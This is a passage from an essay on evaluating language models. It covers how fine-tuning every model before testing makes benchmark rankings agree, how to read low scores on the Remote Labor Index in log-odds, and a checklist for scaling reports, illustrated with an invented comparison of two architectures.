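Two models can score differently on a benchmark because one is more capable or because one has trained more on similar tasks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to remove the second cause by fine-tuning each model on a benchmark's training set before testing it on that benchmark. They applied the same procedure to 61 openly available models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

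They compared the resulting rankings with those from testing the models without the preparation. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Without the preparation, $\tau$ averaged 0.52 across pairs of benchmarks, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 76 percent of model pairs on average. With it, $\tau$ averaged 0.76, or agreement on 88 percent. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had one of the largest changes, with its average agreement with the other benchmarks rising from 0.23 to 0.74. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately without the preparation, at 0.55, compared with 0.84 with it.

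After the models received the same preparation, a single component explained 86 percent of the variance in their scores. This favours the view that one general ability underlies the scores, at least for models of this size. Much of what had looked like differences in separate abilities apparently came from unequal preparation.

The result also bears on the argument about pretraining loss. A comparison of model families found little connection between perplexity and benchmark scores before fine-tuning, but the connection returned afterward. For base models, perplexity measured before fine-tuning also predicted scores after it. So Pachocki and Kaplan can both be right. Loss is a good guide to a base model's potential when every model gets the same further training, but GPT-4.5 and o3 were trained very differently after pretraining.

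Two features of the study may make the method look better than it is. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank the smallest below the largest. The researchers also excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. They had good practical reasons, but the excluded benchmarks might have been the ones where the rankings still disagreed.

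More importantly for scaling, the procedure turns every benchmark into an in-distribution test. A buyer can use the results to choose a model for a task with plenty of training examples, but the results don't show which model will cope if the task then changes. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models were also prepared identically, yet their performance on HANS varied widely.

### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent

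New benchmarks often begin with scores near zero, which are as easy to misread as scores near 100. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real, previously paid freelance projects is judged at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

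In October 2025 the scores were stagnant, or nearly so, in the sense used earlier, and a curve through them would have looked flat. Percentages understate progress near the bottom of the scale, just as they do near the top. The log-odds of a score $s$ are $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which equals capability minus difficulty in the index formula when the slope is 1. The log-odds rise by 2.3 from 2.5 to 21 percent but by only 1.0 from 21 to 41.3 percent, although the second step is slightly larger in percentage points. Most of the improvement in log-odds therefore came while the agents were still failing at least 79 percent of the projects.

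So a low score on a new test is weak evidence of a lasting limit. But the rise doesn't show that size was the cause, because the models also differ in training data, reinforcement learning and the software around them. It is also unclear how far the projects remained out of distribution. Companies that sell agents have good reason to train them on this kind of work, and the score would rise in both the deep world and the contingent one.

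### What a scaling report should contain

Researchers could have avoided most of the misreadings so far with information they had or could easily have collected. A report that claims a gain from scale, or the end of such gains, should follow roughly this procedure.

1. Before training, fix the rule for choosing settings and for ending each run, and say which examples serve that purpose. If out-of-distribution examples help to choose the model, use others for the final test. This rule can matter more than the architecture, as early stopping did on COGS.
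2. Match the training data and the compute, or report both. Two networks with equal numbers of parameters can need very different amounts of arithmetic, especially if one reuses its layers.
3. Train several seeds at each size and give the score of every run. Nobody will pretrain a frontier model five times, so for the largest size the spread among smaller models has to serve as a rough guide.
4. State the number of test items and the estimated ceiling. The audit behind that estimate should include questions that the models got right as well as their failures.
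5. Search the training data for the test items and for close variants. Where the data are secret, write new items, or prepare all the models equally and say that the comparison is now about potential.
6. Break the out-of-distribution score down by what changed.
7. Plot both scores against size on a scale that stretches the ends. With a ceiling $c$, a suitable one is $\ln\frac{s}{c-s}$, the log-odds with the unattainable part removed. The probit scale behind accuracy on the line does much the same job.

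Since the estimate of $c$ matters most near the ceiling, the report should also show how the curves change under other plausible ceilings.

### Two architectures at three sizes

In an invented example of the procedure, researchers train architectures A and B on the same data, with five seeds at each of three sizes. The in-distribution test has 5,000 items and a ceiling of 98 percent, because an audit found that 2 percent of the answers are unusable. A program generates the out-of-distribution test, so its ceiling is 100 percent. Half of that test has longer inputs than any in training, and the other half has new combinations of familiar parts. The table gives mean scores, with the transformed value in brackets. No run of A scored above 50 percent out of distribution, so the last column counts only the runs of B that did.

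| Parameters | A, in distribution | B, in distribution | A, out of distribution | B, out of distribution | B's successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 90.0% (2.4) | 86.0% (2.0) | 20% (−1.4) | 21% (−1.3) | 0 of 5 |
| 1 billion | 96.0% (3.9) | 95.0% (3.5) | 24% (−1.2) | 37% (−0.5) | 2 of 5 |
| 10 billion | 97.4% (5.1) | 97.2% (4.8) | 27% (−1.0) | 60% (0.4) | 4 of 5 |

In the first column of scores, A gains 6 points and then 1.4. These scores alone show that little room is left on this test, but not that the gains from scale are nearly exhausted. A's distance from the ceiling shrinks from 8 points to 2 and then to 0.6. In the transformed values, A gains 1.5 and then 1.2, so most of the apparent slowdown comes from the ceiling. The first column also doesn't show whether A has mastered the task.

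B's in-distribution column gives the same impression, and together the two columns suggest that A is the better design at small sizes and that the choice stops mattering at 10 billion parameters. The first conclusion is sound, since a 4-point gap on 5,000 items is about six standard errors. At the largest size the gap is 0.2 points, or ten items, with a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the test no longer separates the models. This doesn't show that they have become equally good. A company that chose by this test would probably take A, which has led at every size.

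As size grows a hundredfold, A gains only 7 points in the first out-of-distribution column, while B gains 39 in the neighbouring one. Someone who had tested only A might make the opposite mistake and conclude that scale doesn't help under distribution shift. The results support that conclusion for A, in this range of sizes and on this mixture of changes, but B's gain shows that it isn't a general rule.

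Size seems mainly to have made B's runs more likely to succeed, as in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, although B's column alone suggests steady improvement. At 10 billion parameters, the runs scored 25, 66, 69, 70 and 70 percent, so the mean of 60 isn't typical of any of them, and one run did no better than A. Five seeds are too few to establish this pattern in detail. Two successes out of five and four out of five are quite compatible with an unchanged success rate, though none out of five against four out of five is just enough to suggest a real difference. The comparison between A and B at the largest size is firmer. The gap is 33 points, or 3.7 standard errors, and nearly all of that error comes from variation between B's runs, with very little from the number of test items.

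At 10 billion parameters, A and B both average 42 percent on the subset with new combinations, but on the subset with longer inputs B averages 78 percent and A averages 12. All of B's advantage is therefore on length, so the claim should be narrowed again, from "B generalises better" to "B handles longer inputs better". For applications that need new combinations, there is no reason to prefer B, and neither architecture is good enough to rely on.

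Suppose, finally, that B needs 30 percent more computation than A at each size, so the comparison arguably favours B. If extra computation helps as much as extra size, we can estimate B's advantage from the trend in its column. B's transformed score rises by about 0.9 for each tenfold increase in size, so 1.3 times the computation would add about 0.1, or between 2 and 3 points near a score of 60 percent. That's far too little to explain a lead of 33 points. On the in-distribution test, the same extra computation would add about 0.15 on the transformed scale. At 10 billion parameters, that is roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to detect with 5,000 items.
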